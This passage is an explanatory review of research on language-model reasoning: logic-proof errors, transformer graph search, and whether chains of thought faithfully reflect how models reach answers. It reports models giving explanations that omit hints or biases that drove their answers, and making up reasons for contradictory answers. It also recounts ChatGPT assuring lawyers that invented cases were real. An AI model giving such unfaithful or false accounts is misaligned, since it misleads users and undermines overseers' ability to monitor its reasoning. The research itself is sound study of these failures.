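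The statements are bare symbols such as A4 and A10. In an easier task, with slightly fuller notation and usually no more than three basic symbols per problem, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 99% of the conclusions when minor slips were allowed, while GPT-4o proved 15%. So the best recent models can deduce well without meaningful words, at least in problems of this size.

GPT-5.1 scored 97% on this task but found a derivation for only 22% of the LogicGraph problems. The tests differ in many ways, and the model's settings may have differed too, since Wu and colleagues list GPT-5.1 among general-purpose models. So a low score in one test is weak evidence that a model can't deduce.

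The harder task has 300 problems, many of them disguised puzzles about colouring graphs or fitting pigeons into too few holes. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the conclusions, GPT-5.2 53%, Claude Opus 4.5 44% and o3 22%. In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini inferred that the symbols described a graph and reasoned about the graph directly. The numbering may have helped, because the three symbols for each node are consecutive in the printed example. No model reached 40% on the problems that required combining many small constraints into a single count.

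Many failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding from "it is snowing or raining" that it is raining. Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "A4 implies A10", which is like concluding that the bulb has failed because the lamp is dark and a failed bulb would make it dark.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou then took one invalid step from each of 928 faulty proofs by nine leading models and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the step was valid. The models rejected every step and gave a suitable counterexample for each, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A model that simply rejected everything could not have supplied these counterexamples. The models also rated the mistakes as easy to spot, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

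A model can therefore write a step that it would reject if asked about that step alone, so an invalid explanation doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant rule of logic. Giving each step back to the model to check separately may be a simple safeguard. This should work best when every premise is written down, as in these proofs, and less well for everyday explanations, which leave many premises unstated.

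Models also failed in ways other than inventing steps. On some problems, o3 returned an empty proof and described the problem as "too complex to resolve within given constraints". An empty proof is less likely to mislead than one that looks complete but has a hidden gap. GPT-5.2 once claimed that a provable conclusion didn't follow, and offered a false counterexample.

### One bad step among good ones

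One false fact can make a mostly valid argument misleading. Suppose a model goes through 20 real friendships correctly, invents one between George and Heather, and finds that four colours of shirt aren't enough. That conclusion can be false even if the rest of the reasoning is valid. GPT-4's defence of "neutral" in the 2024 study had the same form.

An invented step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The wheat study was completed, according to the problem, although Qwen's argument didn't prove it. The graph-colouring models also invented edges in many responses that reached the right answer, sometimes because the graph was impossible to colour anyway. Someone who checks only the answers would miss these invalid explanations.

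Reading the explanation may not help either, if the reader fills in the missing steps. In another LogicGraph problem, the model QwQ-32B drew a conclusion from two true statements but left out the rule needed to derive it. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language models acting as judges accepted it, probably because they supplied the rule themselves.

In that case the problem included the missing rule, so filling the gap did not make the conclusion false. A reader who fills a gap by assuming that George and Heather are friends will reach a false conclusion. The two steps can read equally well, but readers can tell them apart by checking whether the problem contains the missing statement. An ordinary explanation doesn't come with a complete list of facts, so readers have to judge from their own knowledge whether the missing statement is true.

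## What transformers can compute and learn on branching graphs

To follow a branch of a graph, a model only has to look up the edge that leaves the current node, move to the node at its other end, and repeat. A model that fails may be unable to do these lookups, may have learned the task badly, or may have had to write its answer in an awkward order. Experiments on small networks help separate these causes because researchers can control everything a network sees in training.

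Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer it updates its representation of every token using information from other tokens. In a standard language model, this information comes only from earlier tokens.

### Copying along a branch

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks on star graphs, which have the same shape as the graphs in the alternative-path test. Suppose two branches leave the central node, 7, one running 7, 3, 9, 4, 1 and the other 7, 8, 2, 6, 5. The network receives the eight edges in random order, each with the node nearer the centre first, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 1. It has to output the path between them, 7, 3, 9, 4, 1.

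Language models usually learn to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. When the network has to predict 9, the 3 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 3 and copy the other end. It can predict 4 and 1 the same way, but not 3, because two edges begin with 7. To choose between them, the network must trace the path back from the goal, 1, through 4 and 9 to 3 before it writes the first step.

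The network can therefore make three of the four predictions by copying. Without that shortcut, learning to predict 4 from the goal would help it learn to predict 9, and then 3. Once it can copy, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn the backward search, and it has to learn the whole search from predicting the first node alone. The feedback from that prediction is all or nothing, because a network that gets one backward step wrong still arrives at the wrong node, even if it gets most of the steps right.

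The team trained three networks on 200,000 examples: a small transformer, a larger transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text (GPT-2), and Mamba, which has a different design. They then tested the networks on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of correct paths for branches of five nodes, including the centre.

| Branches | Guessing | Path from start to goal | Path from goal to start |
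|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48–50 | 98–100 |
| 5 | 20 | 19–20 | 99–100 |
| 10 | 10 | 8–10 | 99–100 |
| 20 | 5 | 0–4 | 0 for two networks, 100 for GPT-2 |

The networks did no better than guessing when they had to give the path from start to goal, but they could follow edges. When given a randomly chosen first node, they followed that branch to its end at least 95% of the time, with up to ten branches. A score of 50% on two branches therefore reflects a random guess at the first node, followed by nearly perfect lookups.

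The same kinds of network learned the task almost perfectly when they had to write the path backwards, which removes the need to guess a branch. The exception was the graph with 20 branches, where the small transformer and Mamba scored zero in both directions, so something other than the choice of branch must have caused them to fail.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also give a mathematical reason why the first node is hard to learn. If a network has |C| candidate operations for each of l steps, only one of the |C|^l possible combinations finds the right node. With ten operations and four steps, there are 10,000 combinations. But they acknowledge that every step in a star graph uses the same operation, so a network biased toward reusing one operation would have only ten possibilities to try. Their experiments are better evidence of the difficulty than this calculation.

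### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. In one experiment, the network had to predict only the first node, so it had nothing to copy, but it still failed. Copying therefore hurts learning by using up the training signal, and preventing copying does not help if the network gets no other signal.

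The layout of the text mattered too. When Frydenlund kept each branch's edges together and put the question before the graph, a standard transformer learned the task in all 11 runs at every size from two to five branches. With the question after the graph, it succeeded in only one of 11 runs with five branches. These successes aren't good evidence of search, because keeping each branch's edges together means the first node of the right branch is always the same distance before the goal in the text. When he shuffled all the edges, the standard transformer failed wherever he put the question.

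A transformer whose tokens could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones did learn the shuffled version. It succeeded in at least 91% of runs at each size when it had extra layers and its training batches paired the same graph with different goals.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that standard transformers can also learn the shuffled task, at least on small graphs. Several unrelated changes to the training worked, including hiding some of the correct earlier nodes so that the network couldn't always copy, setting goals partway along a branch, and mixing branches of different lengths. Frydenlund's explanation is that each change breaks the task into easier pieces of the same kind. For example, finding a goal two steps away is practice for finding one four steps away. None of the methods kept working as the branches became longer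 or more numerous.

Frydenlund also had networks write down the first and last node of every branch before giving the path, and only four of 80 runs learned the task. The networks could identify the nodes and put them in order, but they couldn't match the first node of a branch with its last. Matching a given first node with its endpoint involves no choice between branches, and Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing a branch together from a shuffled list, not planning. Reasoning models had a similar problem on DeepRD's much larger graphs, where they overlooked edges in a long list.

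Changing what the network predicts can also help. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid all the earlier nodes of the answer during training, GPT-2 solved four of six kinds of star graph almost perfectly. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests it worked backwards. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes similar backward reasoning in transformers trained to predict more than one token ahead.

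### The search method one network learned

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on many kinds of directed graphs without cycles. Each example gave the edges, a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The main network had six layers, and its tokens could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It was trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes.

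Whether a network learned to search depended on its training graphs. Ordinary random graphs seldom need much lookahead, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that required more. The team then generated graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and surface clues didn't help. A network trained on these was nearly perfect at every lookahead up to 20, the most that would fit in its input.

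To find out how it did this, the team altered the flow of information between individual tokens and checked whether the answer changed. For nearly all the problems they examined, they traced the answer to a method they call path-merging. For each node, the network keeps a record of the other nodes reachable from it. If node 1's record includes node 3, and node 3's record includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's record. The network does this for all the nodes at once.

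Each layer can at most double the distance covered, so five rounds of merging can join nodes up to 32 steps apart. The network didn't always make the largest merge available, which may be why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

For networks with eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the share of runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the network bigger didn't clearly help, since on graphs of 31 nodes Saparov and colleagues found no consistent relation between a network's size and the training it needed.

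They also taught networks to write out a search step by step, following one route and backing up at dead ends. This was easier to learn, and three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs still took more training. Bigger networks learned from fewer examples, but the extra computing they needed cancelled out that advantage. The team concludes that scale alone is unlikely to produce reliable search, but allows that much larger models might behave differently.

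The team repeated the experiment with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and learning followed much the same course. These networks had been trained on no other text, so "Alex" carried no more meaning for them than a number would. The result therefore does little to support the 2024 study's assumption that sentences and symbols are interchangeable.

### What theory guarantees

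Theorems about transformers mostly concern whether a network with the right parameters exists, but training may never find those parameters. Many of the theorems are about connectivity, meaning whether any path joins two nodes.

*Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that a network with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and a size at most polynomial in the input length can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. Computer scientists commonly conjecture that these circuits can't decide graph connectivity. If so, any such network will fail on large enough graphs when it has to answer without intermediate steps. The conjecture is unproven, and the limit doesn't rule out success on graphs with a dozen nodes.

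Adding layers as the graph grows gets around the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with d layers can decide connectivity in any graph with at most

2^((d − 20)/2)

nodes. For 40 layers, this gives 2^10, or 1,024 nodes, and every two further layers double the number. The construction joins two short paths into one up to twice as long, much like path-merging. It needs blank tokens as working space, and some parts of the network must be able to see the whole input, which a standard language model can't do. The formula is also only a guarantee, so a network may handle larger graphs than it promises.

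According to Saparov and colleagues, *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford and colleagues, 2024) is among the works showing that transformers need a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) reports that a fixed number of layers is enough if the network's width, the amount of information it holds about each token, grows in proportion to the graph, so the requirement can't hold for every width. This would contradict the conjecture about shallow circuits unless the two rest on different assumptions about what a single layer can compute.

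A transformer can also get around the limit by writing intermediate steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if the chain is long enough for the computation. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a chain of two or three sentences. Saparov and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show whether training can produce such a network.

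### What training finds

A network with enough layers for a task may still learn something else. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, they almost never got every pair of nodes right.

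The team proved that a simplified transformer with L layers has some parameter setting that gives correct answers whenever no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart. Two layers can therefore cover nine steps, exactly the length of each chain. The team also proved that the simplified network can't go further, but only by assuming that none of its weights is negative.

The network had learned a shortcut that predicts two nodes are connected when both have many edges. Ye and colleagues trace this to training graphs with paths longer than the network can handle. The correct method fails on those graphs, so training rewards the shortcut. When the team removed those graphs, both simplified and standard transformers learned the correct method.

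Training can also fail to find a method that the network could use. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models on star graphs of a single depth at a time and asked only for the first node, with no written steps. A small eight-layer transformer could learn graphs with three nodes on each branch beyond the centre, but not four. The shortest branches in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had four, one more than this transformer could learn.

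Much larger models got only a little further. After extra training on the task, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reached a depth of five. The team couldn't train OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but with its reasoning turned off, it reached five from instructions alone and seven with worked examples in the prompt. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

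Large models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight did no better than chance. Some models trained on shallower graphs did beat chance at those depths, so the models could carry out searches that were too deep for them to learn from examples at that depth. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path backwards from the goal before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates.

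Training on easy cases first can close part of this gap. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer, which explores a tree one move at a time, can learn part of the method on trees one level deep and the rest on trees two levels deep, and then search deeper trees. The proof relies on freezing most of the network's parameters for the second stage, which is very different from how developers train a chatbot.

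### From star graphs to the 2024 test

These results suggest another possible explanation for the path-finding failures that Ajwani and colleagues reported. A model that has to write a path from the start to a named endpoint, with no working, must make the hardest choice first. The same model might succeed if it could write the path backwards. Researchers could test this by asking a model for paths in both directions on the same graphs. If the model failed only in the forward direction, the output order would be the cause, and the failure would be little evidence about whether the model can deduce.

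That explanation doesn't work if the test accepts any unused branch, because the first step then needs no search. Even the networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained, which never learned to choose a branch, could follow one almost perfectly. A model that failed this easier version would more likely have trouble with the lookups or with understanding the request.

Extending the argument from star graphs to prose is a bigger step. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel in which a friend turns on the hero and later proves to have been a double agent. The writer has to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. They suggest that a model trained on such novels could learn to predict the revelation from the chapters before it and never learn to plan it. They describe this as speculation and say it would be hard to test.

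Frydenlund considers extending the star-graph results to more complex tasks unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because such small changes make the star graph learnable. He also warns against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search. Nodes in a star graph have no meaning, and he suspects that meaningful ones would make the branches much easier to piece together. For example, the statement that a bulb stays dark in a second lamp suggests that the bulb is faulty, whereas the number 3 gives no hint that it leads to 1.

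A small network's success or failure on star graphs is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-4 argued that a pair of sentences was "neutral". Saparov and colleagues suggest that transformers may use some form of path-merging in general reasoning, storing with each fact a record of what follows from it. But they found the method in networks trained only to search graphs, and haven't tested whether a large language model does anything similar when it writes an explanation.

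## Whether the stated steps produced the answer

A model can write out a correct path without having followed it to get its answer. The networks that learned path-merging, for example, found the next node by combining records for every node at once. If researchers had also taught one of them to print a route edge by edge, every edge could have been real, but the printed steps would not have described how the network found the route.

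The same can happen with factual questions. ChatGPT could have explained its answer about Leonardo DiCaprio by checking both conditions in the question, and that explanation would be valid even if ChatGPT had reached the answer from the film titles alone.

Comparing an explanation with the problem shows only whether the explanation is valid. To test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, researchers can change the input, change the stated steps or examine the model's internal states.

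### Hints that change the answer

In one test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation of the new answer would mention the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used hints of this kind, such as reordering the options so that the right answer to every worked example came in the same position. They found that chains of thought can systematically misrepresent the real reason for an answer. *AI Deception* (2023) describes another of their experiments, in which the race and gender of the people in a story determined the model's guess. The explanations cited other details and did not mention race or gender. *AI Deception* compares this with self-deception in people.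 A simpler account is that the model continued the text with the sort of reasons people usually give, which seldom include race.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the hint test with three small models from Meta and Google. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, another put the answer in a line of metadata, and a third marked it with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. Almost no chain mentioned the metadata or the squares. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the reasoning model Qwen3-32B did somewhat better on one set of questions, omitting the hint in as few as 65% of cases.

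*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, also tested reasoning models with hints. Zaman and Srivastava list it among the studies that found frequent unfaithfulness, but note that it still describes chains of thought as useful for monitoring models. They also cite work by Chua and Evans in which models trained to reason at length mentioned hints more often.

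In Zaman and Srivastava's own experiment, a language model judged whether each chain mentioned the hint. It agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. If all these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, so always answering "no mention" would have matched the labels about 84% of the time. The judge's missed mentions and false reports nearly cancel out, so the overall rates may be about right, but its verdicts on individual chains are unreliable.

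### What a missing hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. Suppose the electrician tests the bulb only because a neighbour suspects it, then reports the test without mentioning the neighbour. His report is incomplete, but it is faithful if his verdict was based on the test. The hint test gives this report the same score as one that describes a test that had no effect on his verdict.

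This comparison favors the models. The hinted answer is one the model did not choose the first time, so it is often wrong. When it is wrong, the steps leading to it must contain a mistake, unlike those in the electrician's test.

To find out whether the written steps matter, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence passes through them. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint, c′ the chain written with it, and p the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Then

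direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c),

with both averaged over many questions. For example, suppose the hinted answer is B, and its probability is 10% with the original question and chain. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If the team instead removes the hint and swaps in the chain written under its influence, and the probability rises to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

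The team used only chains that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and usually smaller with the black squares. Qwen3-32B was an exception because its chains lowered the probability of the hinted answer under the metadata hint.

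So the steps often influenced the answer, rather than being added after it was settled. But a one-sided argument for B tends to make the model more likely to answer B, whatever prompted the argument. A reader still doesn't learn from the steps that a hint towards C might have produced an equally good argument for C.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They drew 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses switch to the hinted answer and m of those mention the hint, the chance is

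1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For Google's Gemma model and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

However, the score rises with k whenever any response mentions the hint. If 40 responses switch and only four of them mention it, the score for k = 16 is already 0.88. A model can therefore score near 0.9 even if it leaves out the hint nine times out of ten. The scores for metadata and black squares barely rose in the small models. The team regards this as evidence against chance mentions, but a mention rate close to zero would also keep the scores nearly flat. The abstract also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, although the experiment drew more responses without making any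 of them longer.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints, because hints are artificial. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the same answer to both would be a contradiction.

In one pair, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its stated reasoning was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and it correctly answered "no". The same reasoning should have led to "yes" when they reversed the question, but the model wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered "no". It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of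 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

Each argument might pass on its own, but together they suggest that something other than the stated rule determined the answers. The team put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if three things were true:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
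- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- It did worse on the version whose right answer went against that lean.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs. DeepSeek's R1 had 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, had 0.04%, or two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, so a few badly worded questions could account for every case in the models with the lowest rates. Stricter filtering had already lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

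Claude's rate of unfaithful pairs was also low partly because it sometimes answered "unknown". With the 1,024-token limit, it gave at least one "unknown" response to 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, it did so for only 6.5%, and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The team checked some of these cases by hand and found that Claude had made up reasons for an answer when it had more tokens, but had declined to answer when it had fewer.

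A model can also give contradictory answers while accurately explaining how it reached each one. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the two answers used the same kind of argument but stated different facts, such as different release dates for the same film. The wording of a question may affect which date the model recalls, and the explanation would then accurately report the date it used. The team thinks this probably doesn't account for all of these cases, because the errors tended to favour the same answer and the models' internal states partly revealed this bias before the reasoning began. The clearest cases of unfaithful explanation are the roughly 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same but the argument changed.

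The team also found gaps in the reasoning given for correct answers to hard mathematics problems. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. This gap makes the proof invalid. It also suggests that the model reached the answer some other way, but doesn't show how.

### Removing the steps

Another test keeps the question the same and changes the explanation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut off chains of thought after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence of five as after all five, the last four sentences probably made no difference to the answer.

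That doesn't prove the explanation false. The model may have worked through the same steps internally before writing them down, and the team points out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. A change of answer doesn't prove the explanation true either, for the same reason that a hint's indirect effect doesn't.

Zaman and Srivastava tried an extreme version of this test on chains that had failed the hint test. They replaced each chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the chains passed in many settings, and up to 72% passed in the larger models. They also trained a model to forget one step, then had it answer without a chain of thought. They counted the whole chain as faithful if forgetting any one step changed the answer. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test this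 way passed.

The two tests often disagreed. Gemma scored relatively well on the test that removed the text, but poorly on the one that removed the knowledge behind a step. A model can rely on what it has just written without relying on the same knowledge when it answers directly, and the word "faithful" covers both kinds of reliance. Both tests are also lenient, because a chain can pass even if only one of its steps influenced the answer.

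### Search records from the wrong maze

A long chain of thought in everyday language is hard to check step by step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training networks on mazes, where a program could check each step. A maze is a graph whose nodes are the open squares and whose edges join neighbouring open squares. The networks had to find a path from a start to a goal on a grid of 30 by 30 squares.

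They trained the networks to write a search record, or trace, before the path. The records came from A* (pronounced "A star"), a search method that resembles breadth-first search but tries the most promising squares first. It ranks each square by

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), then at the start g is 0, h is 1 + 2 = 3, and f is 3. The trace records each square as the search adds it to a list or finishes with it. A program replayed the traces and rejected any that contained an illegal move, failed to reach the goal or didn't match the path the network gave.

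The team also trained networks on shuffled traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace of a search through a different maze. The table gives percentages for tests on the same kind of maze as in training. The last two columns show results when reinforcement learning followed the main training.

| Training examples | Right paths | Right paths with a valid trace | Right paths, after RL | Right paths with a valid trace, after RL |
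|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, no trace | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Mazes without loops, own trace | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Mazes without loops, another maze's trace | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Random walls, own trace | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, another maze's trace | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

The networks trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on the right ones. They learned to write a well-formed search that was unrelated to the maze they were given, and then gave the correct path. Such a trace does not explain how the network found the path. The traces still helped, since the network trained without any solved only 10% of the mazes.

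It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. Extra tokens may let a network do more computation, as the blank tokens do in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. But when the team shuffled only a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as they shuffled more. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the tokens mean.

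Valmeekam and colleagues also describe a pronounced lack of correlation between right paths and valid traces. Their results don't support this for familiar mazes without loops, where nearly 98% of the right paths had valid traces and, under the program's rules, a valid trace should always come with a right path. The connection was weaker elsewhere. In a separate experiment, only 52% of the right paths had valid traces on the mazes that needed the longest searches. But a single bad line made a trace invalid, so the network may still have used the rest of that trace.

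The experiment supports the team's conclusion that intermediate steps need not have a meaning a reader can interpret. But success with irrelevant traces doesn't show that a network trained on the right ones ignores them. To test that, researchers would have to change a line in such a network's trace and see whether the path changed too.

Reinforcement learning, the part of the work most relevant to reasoning models, raised accuracy on the random-wall mazes from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make the steps before them less reliable. These were small networks trained only on mazes, although the team reports broadly similar effects of shuffled traces in a pretrained eight-billion-parameter model.

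The length of a trace was also an unreliable measure of the work behind it. On familiar mazes, the networks wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, but on an unfamiliar kind of maze, this relation disappeared. On grids without walls, one network solved only five of 100 and often wrote until it ran out of space.

### Reading the internal states

The third kind of test compares an explanation with what happens inside the model. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) used questions that need two facts, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. Ingmar Bergman directed it, and he was Swedish. The researchers asked the model for an answer and then an explanation, and checked whether the intermediate fact in the explanation, here "Ingmar Bergman", also appeared in the model's internal states.

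A state is a long list of numbers, so the team had the model translate it into words. They inserted the state from the last token of the question's subject into a new prompt, "What is the following?", and read the model's reply. They repeated this for several layers.

One question was about the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. The model correctly answered William Chomsky, but its explanation named Morris Halle as her husband and William Chomsky as Halle's father. The model's internal states, however, translated to "Noam Chomsky", her actual husband. When the team shifted those states in a direction associated with faithful explanations, the model named Noam Chomsky as the husband.

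The model seems to have used one fact and reported another, but the states came from the name "Carol Chomsky", and Noam Chomsky might appear in them because of the surname, even if the model never worked out whom she married. The answer has the same surname, so the model could also have produced it from the surname alone, without using any intermediate fact.

In two other cases, an explanation's validity and its apparent faithfulness differed. In one, a model correctly answered "Japan" but wrongly gave the company Square Enix as its intermediate fact. Square Enix matched the internal states, so the explanation was invalid but apparently faithful. In the other, the answer was "Germany" and the explanation correctly named the director Wim Wenders, but the team found no trace of him in the states they read.

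When the models answered correctly, the intermediate fact in the explanation matched the internal states 48% of the time for the smallest of three Gemma 2 models, 61% for the middle one, 69% for the largest, and 51% for a Mistral model. Cases like the Chomsky one, where the explanation named a wrong fact but the right one was present internally, made up 3% to 6% of right answers. Explanations like the Wenders one made up 15% to 20%.

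These rates may be too low, because the team read only a few layers at one position and may have missed facts that the model represented elsewhere. They may also be too high, because finding a fact in the model's states doesn't show that the model used it. For a second task, sorting news articles and legal clauses, the team used a stronger test. They removed a concept from the states and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. An explanation's score was the share of its concepts that passed this test. For correct answers on news articles, the mid-sized Gemma model averaged 96% and the largest averaged 74%, so bigger models did not always give more faithful explanations.

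All these models are small by current standards, and the best of them answered only 22% of the two-fact questions correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava also took chains of thought that never used words from the hint, such as "Stanford" or "professor", and translated the output of individual model layers directly into likely words. Words from the hint still appeared among the top candidates, often where the model began a numbered step, wrote "however" or was about to state its answer. The hint seems to have remained active while the model wrote an explanation that didn't mention it.

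### Can a model explain itself at all?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that explanations of this kind can't be faithful. When asked to explain its output, a model predicts text as it does for any other request. A real account of the process would have to refer to the training data, parameters or internal activity behind the output. According to Sarkar, the model can't consult any of these as it writes, so its explanation can't reflect them. He calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. He applies the same argument to prompts that ask for the answer and the explanation together.

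A model can't report on a process it has no access to, but Sarkar's premise that it has no access is too strong for a transformer, which can use the internal states it computed for earlier tokens when it writes later ones. In the Chomsky case, a small change to those states made the model name, in its explanation, the fact that the team had found inside it. That fits the idea that the information was available, although the change may simply have made the model more accurate.

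An explanation can also be accurate when the model has no access to the steps that produced its answer. If a model identified Bergman on the way to "Sweden", it can repeat that step when a user asks for an explanation, and the explanation will match the original steps. Many of the matches that Bhan and colleagues found could have come about this way, so they are evidence that explanations are sometimes accurate, but not that models can observe themselves.

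The argument is weakest when the chain of thought comes before the answer, because the chain is then part of the process that produces the answer. The indirect effects of hints show that it often affects the answer. The maze experiments limit this objection, because the traces in them were also part of that process, yet their content was irrelevant.

Sarkar's practical advice doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that legal databases contained them. Sarkar proposes that when a chatbot is asked for an explanation, it should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. He also recommends separate tools that help people check the output, such as links to sources. The lawyers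 needed to know whether the cases existed, and they could have found out by searching the databases, without learning how ChatGPT produced the names.
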